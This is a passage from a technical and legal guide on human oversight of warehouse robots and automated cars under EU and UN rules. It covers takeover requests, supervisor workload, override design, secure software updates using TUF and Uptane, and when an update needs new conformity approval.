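Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee them understand each system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. Those people must also be able to override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text.

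Since the July amendment, Article 14 can apply to the maker of the example robot only through the requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by 2 August 2028. On that date, the article starts to apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices, which could include a surgical robot.

The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In Osborne Clarke's text of the article, the provider only has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency, not to counteract it. A maker might therefore argue that a warning in the manual and an hour of training are enough. An authority that wants more would do better to rely on the article's first paragraph, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively.

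Parts of Article 14 suit a system that gives advice better than one that moves. The power to reverse an output helps a manager who disagrees with a recommendation to reject a job applicant, but it can't undo a collision. A human also can't check every result from the example robot's person detector, which decides many times a second whether someone is in view. The stop button and the duty to explain the system's limits are easier to apply to machinery.

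The European Union's July regulation lists the articles of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The list omits Article 26, which obliges the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The maker will therefore have to provide a usable supervisor's desk, but the duty to staff it with enough capable people will have to come from general workplace safety law.

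### The driver who is asked to resume control

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules for cars on handing control to a person. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' regulation-tracking page, *UN Regulation No. 157*, lists further amendments that countries and industry proposed in 2025, so a maker should check the figures below against the current text.

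While the system is active, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. If it reaches the limits of what it can do, it issues a transition demand, a request to the driver to take over. The request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's built-in screens must stop. Within four seconds, the signals become more insistent, and they must include a vibration unless the car is stationary. The car keeps driving itself throughout.

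If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting, but may start at once after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, which might be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes, and is otherwise its own lane. It brakes at no more than 4 m/s², except for very short periods or after a severe failure.

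At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², or 524 m in total. The United Nations regulation requires its sensors to detect objects only up to 150 m ahead at that speed. The car covers that distance in just over four seconds, so it has to avoid an obstacle by itself, which it can do by braking at 5 m/s² to stop within 130 m. The transition demand is for problems that leave more time, such as a motorway exit or worsening weather.

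The system also has to check whether the driver is available to take over. It must issue a transition demand if the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. If it has not detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

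If a driver loses consciousness just after the last sign, these limits allow 30 seconds before the warning, 15 seconds of warning and at least ten seconds of transition demand. The car can therefore drive for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop. This is acceptable only because the system can drive safely without the driver until then.

A driver can be available without being attentive. Someone watching a film blinks and moves their head, for example, but may not know what is in the next lane. During a transition demand, gripping the wheel alone ends automated driving only if the system confirms that the driver is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. A driver who holds the wheel and firmly steers, brakes or accelerates can take over without this check, although the force needed to override the steering depends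 partly on the driver's attentiveness.

### Can people do what these rules assume?

People are poor at monitoring a machine that almost always works because the longer they watch for a rare signal, the more likely they are to miss it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses it by requiring makers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration and not to overload the operator with information. Like the car regulation, it relies more on the operator responding well to alerts than on constant attention.

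Responding to an alert still takes time. Suppose a supervisor needs 1 s to notice it, 3 s to find the right robot on the screen, 4 s to understand the picture and 1 s to press stop. In those 9 s, the example robot travels 13.5 m at full speed. Even if the supervisor were three times as fast, the robot would travel 4.5 m. A maker should therefore never count on the remote supervisor to prevent a collision. The supervisor's task should begin after the robot has stopped by itself.

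Drivers, too, can put both hands on the wheel quickly but need longer to work out where the surrounding cars are and what they are about to do. How much longer depends on what the driver was doing before, how heavy the traffic is and how urgent the request sounds. An average takeover time is therefore a poor basis for a design. Suppose drivers need 4 s on average, but one in 50 needs more than 10 s. If 10,000 cars each issue one request a day, about 200 drivers a day will take more than 10 s, and their cars may have to begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. Makers should therefore test that manoeuvre as an ordinary part of driving, not as a rare last resort.

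Trials can easily overstate how well people respond. Volunteers who know they are being tested in a simulator for 20 minutes will be more alert than an employee in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift. A convincing trial would use ordinary staff or drivers, last as long as the real task and include unexpected requests. It would report the slowest responses and the wrong ones as well as the average. Small trials can also miss failures. If all 60 participants respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, when there are no failures, is roughly three divided by the number of participants.

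Over-reliance is harder to test because it develops over weeks. Suppose the example robot stops whenever something unclear blocks its path and asks the supervisor whether it may go on. If each of the 500 robots asks once every two hours, supervisors receive 2,000 requests in an eight-hour shift. If the right answer is "yes" to 199 of every 200 requests, supervisors will soon expect to press "yes", but the other ten requests per shift are dangerous to approve. If supervisors recognise nine of them, they approve one dangerous start per shift across the fleet, and only the robot's own scanner prevents an accident.

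Better design can reduce automation bias. The maker could replace the "yes" button with a question about what is blocking the path, so that the supervisor has to look. It could also mix in recorded scenes with known answers to measure how often supervisors miss a hazard, provided that these tests never delay a real request. A warning in the manual would not make supervisors look or measure how often they miss hazards.

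Keeping a supervisor attentive is still a problem when robots are more reliable. If each robot in a group of 20 needs help only once every 200 hours, their supervisor receives a request about every ten hours. Many shifts would pass without one, so the supervisor would have little practice in responding. The employer could give the supervisor regular exercises or other work that can be interrupted, but should not expect them to watch 20 screens on which nothing happens.

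### How many robots one person can supervise

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor, so makers and employers have to work it out. A simple queue model, known as M/M/1, gives a first estimate. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that handling times vary randomly around an average, and that one person deals with the requests one at a time, in order of arrival. The mean wait before the supervisor turns to a request is:

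mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number the supervisor could handle per hour without a break. Suppose each robot asks for help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes on average. Twenty robots then send 10 requests an hour, and the supervisor could handle 30. The mean wait is 10 / (30 × 20) hours, or one minute. With 40 robots, it is 20 / (30 × 10) hours, or four minutes.

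| Robots per supervisor | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1 minute | 6% |
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 40 | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 50 | 83% | 10 minutes | 55% |

Doubling the number of robots from 20 to 40 quadruples the wait, because requests sometimes come in bunches and a busier supervisor has fewer free minutes to catch up. At 60 robots, the work fills the whole hour and the queue in the model grows without limit. A real queue would level off, because a robot that is already waiting sends no new requests. For the same reason, the waits in the table are slightly too long.

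Unequal handling times have a larger effect in the other direction. Suppose nine requests out of ten take one minute and the tenth takes 11 minutes, perhaps because the supervisor has to send someone into the aisle. The average handling time is still two minutes, but the mean wait rises from 1 to 1.6 minutes with 20 robots, and from 4 to 6.5 minutes with 40. The employer can shorten the waits by letting supervisors share their robots. If two people jointly look after 40 robots, the mean wait is 15 seconds, compared with one minute if each looks after 20. But both must know the whole area, and the system has to prevent them from giving orders to the same robot.

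A four-minute wait for the supervisor is a minor delay if the robot is in a quiet aisle, but people could die if it is in front of an emergency exit. A request from a robot at an exit should go to the front of the queue, and the staff on site need a way to move the robot without waiting for the supervisor.

The model fails when many robots stop for the same reason. A power cut that takes down the warehouse's radio network stops every robot at once, even though they run on batteries. The requests are no longer independent and arrive together when the network returns. If one supervisor has to check 20 robots at two minutes each, the last one waits 38 minutes and the average wait is 19 minutes, compared with one minute in normal operation. With 40 robots, the last one waits 78 minutes. A faulty software update or a fire alarm can have the same effect.

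An employer with only enough supervisors for an average hour will have far too few after such an event. A button that restarts every robot at once would be very tempting but dangerous, because people may have walked into the aisles while the robots stood still. The law also allows a supervisor to start a robot only while they can see its working area.

A better solution is to reduce the number of robots that need a person. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stop if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Robots whose protective devices work and whose surroundings are clear could therefore restart one after another. If 17 of the 20 restart this way, the supervisor has to check only three, and the last one waits four minutes. However, after someone has pressed an emergency stop, the robots must not restart until a person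 has deliberately released it.

### When an override causes harm

An override lets a person make things worse. A startled driver may pull the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. A supervisor may restart a robot that stopped for a good reason not visible on camera, or send the order to the wrong robot. An unnecessary stop can also do harm, for example by leaving a robot in an escape route or a car just beyond a bend.

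Some designers conclude that the machine should sometimes refuse an order. The United Nations regulation permits this only when the system detects that the driver's input is creating an imminent risk of collision. The risk is imminent if the car could no longer avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². The system may then reduce or suppress the driver's steering, accelerating or braking. This exception seems inconsistent with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system at any time.

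A machine that overrules a person must be right about the danger, but people need an override most when the machine is wrong. If a driver swerves to avoid a plank that the sensors missed, and the sensors falsely report a car in the next lane, the system would keep the car heading for the plank. If the next lane really is occupied, suppressing the swerve may save lives. Whether the system should intervene depends on whether it or the driver is more likely to be mistaken at that moment, and the regulation lets makers decide whether to use the exception. The car must at least record each time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input, with the time and software version, so that investigators can later check whether the driver or the system was correct.

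The European Union's machinery law, by contrast, does not allow anything to block a stop command. This is reasonable for a slow robot that stays upright, because stopping it is nearly always safer than letting it continue. If an abrupt stop would be dangerous, the designer should choose a gentler one. If the machine's software could override a stop command, people would have no dependable protection when that software is at fault.

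Letting a machine refuse an order is useful when the order is to start. The example robot's scanner can block a start order when someone is in the way, and if the scanner is mistaken, the person who gave the order loses only a little time. The supervisor's screen should therefore send a stop order after a single press but require confirmation for a start or a move. It can show the robot's number and a live picture next to the button, while the robot flashes a light so that people nearby know which one is about to move.

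Confirmation steps also protect against accidental takeovers in cars. The off switch for automated lane keeping must resist unintentional use, for example by requiring a double press, and the system must ensure that the driver is controlling the steering when it switches off. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on afterwards, so the driver is still protected against a sudden mistake.

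## Delivering software updates securely

The example robot's stop function, its person detector and the supervisor's screen all depend on software, which the maker can replace years after selling the robot. Anyone else who replaced it could shrink the zone in which the scanner triggers a stop. Two EU laws, which take effect about eleven months apart, address this danger. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to protect its software, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to keep supplying security fixes.

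### What machinery law requires

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, "Protection against corruption", requires makers to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. In the example robot, these include the safety controller's program, the person detector's parameters and the size of the scanner's zone. The warehouse map would also count if it contains the speed limits for blind corners.

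The robot must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and be able to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. After an accident, an inspector can then find out which version of the detector was running without asking the maker. A menu on the robot's panel would be enough, but a database at the maker's head office probably would not, because the duty applies to the machine.

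The robot must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. The same applies to hardware that gives access to critical software, such as a service port under a cover.

Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of these interventions and of every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale. Each entry must remain available for five years after the upload. A version uploaded in March 2028 therefore stays in the log until March 2033, even if the maker replaces it a week later. The requirement does not cover the version on the robot at delivery, so the maker should record it separately to have a complete history.

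The log exists "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Read strictly, this prevents the maker from using it to find out why a robot hit a shelf, so a maker who wants the data for that purpose should keep a second record.

The European Union's July 2026 regulation left both sections unchanged. The AI requirements still to be added to machinery law will have to reflect the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, which also cover attacks on training data.

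### The draft European standard

The Machinery Regulation does not define "adequate" protection, but the planned standard EN 50742 is meant to. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, last amended on 5 October 2026, reports that the final draft is with the national standards bodies for the approval vote. The details below come from the December 2025 draft, published for comment as CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), and may have changed since.

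The draft counts updating firmware or changing calibration data as an intervention, but not opening a safety gate or replacing a module with an identical spare. The log has to identify each version, for instance by its number or a checksum, but need not contain the software. Each entry needs a time or a running count so that investigators can put the entries in order. If someone deletes the log, the machine must record the deletion. Where digital evidence is not reasonably practicable, a broken seal is acceptable as evidence.

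The designer assigns each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. The level depends on how easily an attack could succeed and how severe the injury would be. CENELEC's draft excludes the chance that anyone would choose this machine as a target, because nobody can predict it. The levels differ in how the machine must check its software:

| Level | Typical use | Check of installed safety software | Check of a new file's authenticity |
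|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely isolated safety system | None | None |
| 1 | Low attack potential | At start-up | None |
| 2 | Moderate attack potential | At start-up and periodically | At installation, for example by signature |
| 3 | Significant or critical attack potential, such as an internet connection | Cryptographic, at start-up and periodically | At installation, by cryptographic signature or equivalent |

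The example robot receives updates over the internet and can crush someone, so its stop functions need level 3. At this level the robot must also have secure boot, which checks the software's signature each time the robot starts. If the check fails, the robot must return to an earlier version or go to a safe state.

Security measures must not weaken the safety functions. Suppose a cryptographic check delays the example robot's protective stop by 0.1 s. In that time, the robot at full speed and a person walking towards it close the gap by 0.31 m, so the minimum distance increases from 2.03 m to 2.34 m.

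None of the draft's four levels expressly requires a machine to refuse a genuine but outdated software version. Level 3 requires communication protocols that reject replayed messages, but an old file can also arrive on a technician's memory stick with a signature that is still valid. Makers should therefore add a version check even if the final standard does not require one.

Makers who already follow IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, may use selected parts of it instead of these levels.

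### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

Machinery law requires a robot to be protected, but the maker's duty to offer updates comes from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The maker must deal with vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long customers are expected to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. The maker must also document how it chose the period. If it expects the example robot to work for 12 years, it should plan for about 12 years of fixes.

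When buyers purchase a robot, they must be able to see the month and year in which its support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years or until the end of the support period, whichever is later. The updates must be free, although a maker and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

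Where technically feasible, the maker must supply security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. A warehouse can then fix a vulnerability in a robot's Wi-Fi software without also installing a new route planner in its busiest month. Separation works less well for learned components. If someone discovers a jacket pattern that makes the person detector miss the wearer, the maker may have to retrain the detector, which can change how it responds to other people. The maker must then check whether the change needs a new approval.

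The maker may limit its fixes to the latest version of the software if earlier customers can upgrade without paying for the new version or for changes to their equipment. If release 9 of the robot's software needs a faster computer, the maker must keep fixing release 8 or pay for the computers.

The Act makes automatic security updates the default "where applicable", with an easy way to opt out or postpone them. Its recitals exclude products whose users would not expect automatic updates, especially in industrial environments where an update could interfere with operations. The example robot is probably excluded. It could still download updates automatically if it waits for permission to install them.

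Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are subject to these update duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If the customer receives all 500 robots before that date, the Act will not guarantee security updates for them, although its reporting duties will still apply. A customer buying in 2026 or 2027 should write a support period into the contract.

### Road vehicles

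The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover cars, because they have their own rules. UN Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity and UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. The EU has applied both to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Under both regulations, an authority examines the car and also audits the maker's processes for managing security risks and updates. It issues certificates for these processes that last up to three years. Regulation 155 lists threats the maker must consider, including misuse of the update process and attacks that keep legitimate updates from reaching the car. Regulation 156 requires the maker to identify the vehicles an update is meant for, check that the update is compatible with their last known configuration and assess whether it affects an approved system.

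Cars also carry software identification numbers that relate to their approvals. Automated lane keeping has one such number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. The number changes when an update changes the software in a way that matters for the approval.

Machinery law requires no comparable audit of the update process. The Cyber Resilience Act sets requirements for the process but lets the makers of most products assess their own compliance. A buyer of warehouse robots therefore has more reason than a car buyer to ask how the maker protects its signing keys.

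### How a machine can trust an update

Makers usually protect a software file with a digital signature, which they compute from the file with a secret key. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file since it was signed. With a simple signature, however, a thief who steals the secret key can sign any file, and an old version still passes the check after the maker has found a dangerous fault in it.

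The Update Framework, known as TUF, addresses both problems. Academic security researchers and developers of the Tor anonymity network published its basic design in 2010. TUF divides the authority to approve software among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed list:

- The root role lists the public keys that belong to every role. The maker keeps the root keys offline, for instance in a safe, and uses them to replace any key that has been stolen.
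- The targets role lists the approved files, with the length and cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. This list defeats an attacker who alters a file or sends an endless one to fill the robot's storage.
- The snapshot role records which versions of the lists belong together. Without it, an attacker could combine a new list for the detector with an old one for the safety controller, although the maker never tested that combination.
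- The timestamp role states which snapshot is the latest. A server signs a new statement frequently, perhaps every day, so its key has to stay online.

The most important roles can be protected by a threshold, which requires signatures from more than one key. For example, the maker might issue three targets keys to three employees and require signatures from any two. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains at least two is about 0.03%. The thefts would not be independent if all three employees kept their keys on laptops managed by the same administrator. If one employee loses a key, the other two can still release an urgent fix.

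Expiry dates defeat freeze attacks. In a freeze attack, someone who controls the network cannot forge an update but can hide one by repeatedly sending the robot an old but genuine response that lists no new update. If timestamps expire after one day, the robot detects within a day that its information is out of date. It should then alert someone and keep working, because an expired timestamp does not mean the installed software has become unsafe. The robot also needs a trustworthy clock, or an attacker can set the clock back and keep the old response valid.

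Version counters prevent rollback attacks, in which an attacker sends genuine but outdated software. Each list has a number that increases with every new version. The robot stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower number.

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of computers from different suppliers. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it. Uptane uses two separate repositories. The image repository provides a list of all approved software, which is signed with keys kept offline. The director repository selects which files each vehicle should install, based on the vehicle's signed reports of its current software. The director's keys have to stay online because it responds to each vehicle individually.

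A computer that performs Uptane's full verification installs a file only if the director and the image repository agree on it. A thief with the director's keys cannot make the computer accept malicious software, because the image repository does not list that software. The thief could still choose an unsuitable file from the approved ones. Uptane therefore allows each file to carry its own release counter, and the computer refuses a file whose counter is lower than that of the installed file.

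Small computers may use partial verification, which checks only the director's list. This saves memory but gives up much of the benefit of having two sources. The example robot's safety controller should perform full verification even if that requires a more expensive chip.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the example robot's maker uses Uptane and signs a new timestamp every day. Robot 217 runs release 7 of the software. Release 8 contains a person detector that the maker has retrained to recognise crouching people. The robot performs these checks:

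1. It asks the director for instructions and receives a signed, unexpired list that tells robot 217 to install release 8.
2. It asks the image repository for a newer root list, finds none and continues to trust the same keys.
3. It receives timestamp 412. The signature fits, the number is higher than the remembered 411, and the expiry date is tomorrow.
4. It receives the snapshot that the timestamp names. According to the snapshot, the current list of approved files is number 32. The robot last accepted number 31.
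5. It receives list 32 and finds valid signatures from two of the three targets keys. The list describes release 8 as a file of 240 MB for this model of robot, with the same hash as in the director's list.
6. It downloads no more than 240 MB, computes the file's hash and compares it with the listed one. The release counter, 8, is higher than the installed 7, so the robot stores the file and waits for permission to install it.

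Suppose an attacker controls the warehouse's Wi-Fi and has kept copies of everything the maker's server sent a year earlier, when release 5 was current. Release 5 has a flaw that lets anyone on the network raise the robot's speed limit. The attacker sends the old files to robot 217. Every signature is genuine, and a robot that checked only signatures would install release 5. But the year-old timestamp has the number 47 and expired long ago, so robot 217 rejects it and never downloads the software.

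An attacker might also have stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys from the maker's server. The attacker could then sign a fresh timestamp 413 and a new snapshot, but the snapshot would have to name a list of approved files. The robot would refuse the list from a year ago because its number is below 32, and a new list 33 would require two of the three offline keys. If the attacker also has the director's keys, and list 32 still contains release 5, only the release counter stops the attack. Makers should therefore use release counters and also remove unsafe releases from the list.

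The CENELEC draft does not require a log entry for an update attempt that changes nothing. The maker should still log rejected updates, because a robot that rejects 40 update files in one night is probably under attack.

### Installing the update on a machine that moves

A 300 kg robot that restarts during an update could injure someone standing next to it. According to IBF Solutions, EN 50742 aims to guarantee functional safety during and after updates. Neither The Update Framework nor Uptane ensures this by itself, because both mainly verify that the machine has received the right file.

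The robot should install updates only in its safe state, and preferably in its dock with the deck lowered. It also needs enough battery charge to finish. UN Regulation 156 similarly requires carmakers to ensure that a car has enough power to complete an update, and that nobody can drive it during an installation that would make driving unsafe.

The warehouse should choose when updates are installed, because a maker in another time zone does not know that a delivery arrives at 5 a.m. or that a technician is working beside the dock. The supervisor can approve an installation period, and the robot then postpones the update if its own conditions for installing are not met.

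The emergency stop must keep working during the installation. This is easy if the update affects only the driving computer, because the example robot's stop has its own path through the safety controller. It is harder when the safety controller itself needs new software. The button should then also act directly on the motors' power switch, so that pressing it keeps the power off even while the controller is blank. Half-installed software must not determine whether the robot may move.

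Before driving again, the robot should test its safety functions. It can check that each channel of the emergency stop cuts the power, that the scanner reacts to a test object and that the motors cannot turn against the closed brakes. It can also test the new detector on 200 recordings with known correct results. If the detector found the person in all 200 recordings in the laboratory but finds the person in only 193 on the robot, something went wrong in the transfer or on the robot's processor.

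The settings need the same attention as the software. Suppose the warehouse has set the scanner's zone to 3 m, just enough for full speed after allowing for reach and measurement error. If the update restores a factory setting of 2 m, the zone is long enough for only about half that speed, but all the hardware tests would still pass. The robot should therefore compare its settings before and after the update, and stay parked until a person approves any unexpected difference.

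If a test fails, the robot should return to the last approved version. Engineers usually provide two storage areas so that it can. A robot running release 7 from one area writes release 8 into the other, then starts release 8 on trial. If release 8 crashes, fails a test or does not report success within a set time, a small and rarely changed program starts release 7 again. A power cut during the write does no harm, because release 7 is still complete. UN Regulation 156 likewise requires a car to restore its previous version or go to a safe state after a failed update.

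The robot has to restore the whole approved combination of software versions. If the update succeeds on the safety controller but fails on the driving computer, both must return to their old versions, because the maker may never have tested the new controller software with the old driving software. The robot should also keep a copy of the old warehouse map until the trial is over, because if release 8 has converted the map to a new format, release 7 may be unable to read it.

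### When the maker needs the old version back

A version counter can prevent the maker from rolling back a faulty release. Suppose release 8 passes every test, but two weeks later pickers notice that robots brake late for people carrying large boxes. The maker wants to reinstate release 7, but the robots have recorded counter 8 and reject release 7, just as they would if an attacker had sent it.

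Raising the counter only after a release has passed a trial solves part of the problem. During the trial of release 8, robot 217's counter is still 7, so the robot can return to release 7 without anyone's permission. But the trial cannot last for weeks, because until it ends an attacker could force the robot back to release 7 by making release 8 appear to fail.

After the trial, the maker can publish the old software under a new number. It builds release 9 from the code of release 7, signs it with two keys and sends it out as an ordinary update. The robots accept it because 9 is higher than 8. In plain TUF, the maker does not have to build a new file, because the counters belong to the lists. It can sign list 33 and name release 7 in it again. An attacker cannot do this without two of the offline keys.

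Some designs keep a separate minimum version, which the maker raises only after finding a dangerous flaw in earlier releases. If the minimum is version 6, the robots accept an authorised return from version 8 to 7 but never to 5. This gives the maker more freedom to go back to earlier versions, but it only works if someone remembers to raise the minimum each time such a flaw is found.

None of these methods helps if release 8 also closed a serious security hole, because going back to release 7 would reopen it. The maker then has to combine the old detector with the new security fix and test the result. Until that corrected version is ready, the warehouse can run the robots at a lower speed or park them. Issuing security updates separately, as the Cyber Resilience Act encourages, would help here. If the maker had issued the fix on its own as release 8 and the new detector as release 9, it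 could withdraw the detector and keep the fix.

An attacker who steals the timestamp key could also exploit the counters by signing a timestamp with an enormous number, which would make every genuine timestamp look outdated. To recover, the maker uses TUF's root role to sign a new root list that replaces the stolen key, and the robots then discard the number they stored under the old key.

### Flaws in Unitree's robots

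In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots used a Bluetooth connection for Wi-Fi setup and protected it with cryptographic keys that were the same in every robot. Anyone within radio range who knew the keys could take full control of the robot's computer. An infected robot could then attack others nearby without human help.

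Makris warned that an attacker could also block a robot from installing new firmware without the owner noticing. Signing the update would not prevent this, because the robot would never install it. A secure boot process makes such tampering harder, because the robot checks its software before running it. Signed reports of the installed version can help the maker notice robots that have stopped updating, although a fully compromised robot may send false reports.

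The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and decided to publish after the company stopped replying in July. A few days after publication, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. From January 2027, it would be hard to argue that a new robot with a flaw like this complies with the rule on connected devices in section 1.1.9.

Earlier in 2025 the same researchers had reported an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Anyone with the right key could use it to control the robots over the internet. Unitree responded that it had shut the service down and no longer made the Go1. The model went on sale in 2021, so a five-year support period like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act would still have covered every Go1 at the time of the report.

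## Deciding whether an update needs new approval

A valid signature shows that an update came from the maker, but not whether the original conformity assessment still covers the updated machine. EU product laws mostly use the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a new assessment, but each law defines it differently.

### The definition in machinery law

Article 3(16) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers physical and digital changes to a machine after its sale or first use. A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all three of these conditions:

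- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either added guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional protective measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

The last condition excludes many dangerous changes. A plain fence sends no signal to the controls, so a change that requires only a fence is not substantial. Suppose an unplanned update makes the example robot's person detector miss one crouching person in ten instead of one in 100, and the remedy is to reinstall the old detector. This change could kill someone, but it is probably not substantial either, because nobody has to add a protective device.

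Recital 26 of the European Union's regulation is broader. It describes a change as substantial if it is unforeseen, raises the risk and requires "new significant protective measures", which might include a much lower speed limit. It also excludes repairs and maintenance that do not affect compliance. But a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot replace its wording.

The old Machinery Directive gave little guidance on which changes required a new CE marking, so machine makers, integrators and national bodies had to judge for themselves. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* describes the new definition as clearer. It is clearer for most physical changes, because an engineer can see whether a press needs a new light curtain wired to its controls, but less so for software, where the remedy is often a changed setting.

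Official guidance on substantial modification is still limited. The component maker recommends continuing to use the German labour ministry's interpretation paper, which was written for the old Directive. The first four chapters of the Commission's guide to the Regulation don't cover substantial modification, but one of the drafting groups is working on it, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

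### The duties that apply to a planned update

Under the European Union's machinery regulation, an update that the manufacturer foresaw or planned cannot be a substantial modification, however much it changes the machine. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to plan for a wide range of updates. Recital 32 limits this advantage by stating that manufacturers should address, in their risk assessment, the software updates they foresee at the time of sale.

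The Regulation does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A maker who writes only "we will improve the software" has not assessed any particular risk. A more convincing plan would name the components that may change, set limits such as a maximum reaction time of 0.2 s, and list the tests for each release. If the maker dates this plan and keeps it in the technical documentation, an authority can later check the update against it.

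Other duties apply whether or not the maker planned the update. Article 10 of the European Union's regulation requires makers to keep machines in series production compliant when the design changes, so every robot sold with release 8 must meet all the requirements. The maker must also keep its declaration of conformity up to date. If it has reason to believe that robots it has sold do not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them, and inform the authorities if they present a risk. The robot must log the update like any other intervention in its software.

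Some updates need approval even though they are not substantial modifications. If a notified body has examined the robot's design and issued a type-examination certificate, the maker must tell that body about any change to the approved type that may affect compliance. The notified body must then approve the change in an addition to the certificate.

Such an assessment need not cover the whole machine again. For machines with certificates under the old Directive, the European Commission's expert group expects notified bodies to issue supplementary certificates covering only the new requirements on cybersecurity, AI, or both. A similar approach would suit later software changes.

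### The tests in other laws

| Law | What triggers a new assessment | Effect of planning the change |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | A higher risk that requires certain protective measures | Excludes it from the definition |
| AI Act | An effect on compliance, or a new intended purpose | Excludes it if the initial conformity assessment covered it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An effect on compliance, a changed level of cybersecurity risk, or a new intended purpose | Helps if the original risk assessment covered the new risk or use |
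| Vehicle type approval | The approval authority's decision on a change to the approved details | Does not remove the duty to inform the authority |

Under the AI Act's test, in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, an unplanned update that makes a detector less accurate could be substantial simply because the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, even if nobody has to add a guard. However, this definition does not apply directly to the example robot because machinery has moved to Section B. The Commission may adopt a similar test in its additions to machinery law. The Act's own test will matter for high-risk AI in a surgical robot from August 2028.

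Under recital 39 of the Cyber Resilience Act (SpringLex, 2024), an update designed to reduce cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification if it doesn't change the product's intended purpose. A new feature is more likely to count as one, because it can give attackers another way in. According to the same text, this is true even if the feature is released together with a security fix.

Under an exception in the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, a security update may be substantial if it introduces risks that the original risk assessment did not foresee, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Examples include a material change in data flows or a new interface that outsiders can reach.

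A machine maker usually decides alone whether an update needs new approval, but for cars the approval authority decides. Under the EU's 2018 vehicle regulation, carmakers must inform the authority of any change to the details recorded in the approval documents. If the car still complies and needs no further tests, the authority revises the documents. If the car needs new tests, the authority may extend the approval, and for larger changes it can require a new one.

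An update can be a substantial modification under one law but not under another. Suppose release 10 lets the maker's technicians watch the example robot's cameras over the internet, a feature nobody planned at the time of sale. This is probably not a substantial modification under machinery law, because although an attacker might misuse the connection, the remedy is encryption and a secure login, not a guard or a measure for stability. Under the Cyber Resilience Act it probably is, because it adds an interface that outsiders can reach and that the original risk assessment did not cover.

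### Case 1: a planned security patch

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the example robot's Wi-Fi software, and the maker issues a patch that changes only the software on the driving computer. The maker could not have known about this flaw when it sold the robot, but its risk assessment covered security patches and described how the maker would test them.

This patch needs no new conformity assessment. Under machinery law it is a planned change, and even if an authority found the plan too vague, the patch creates no risk that requires a new protective device. Under the Cyber Resilience Act it reduces the risk and leaves the robot's purpose unchanged.

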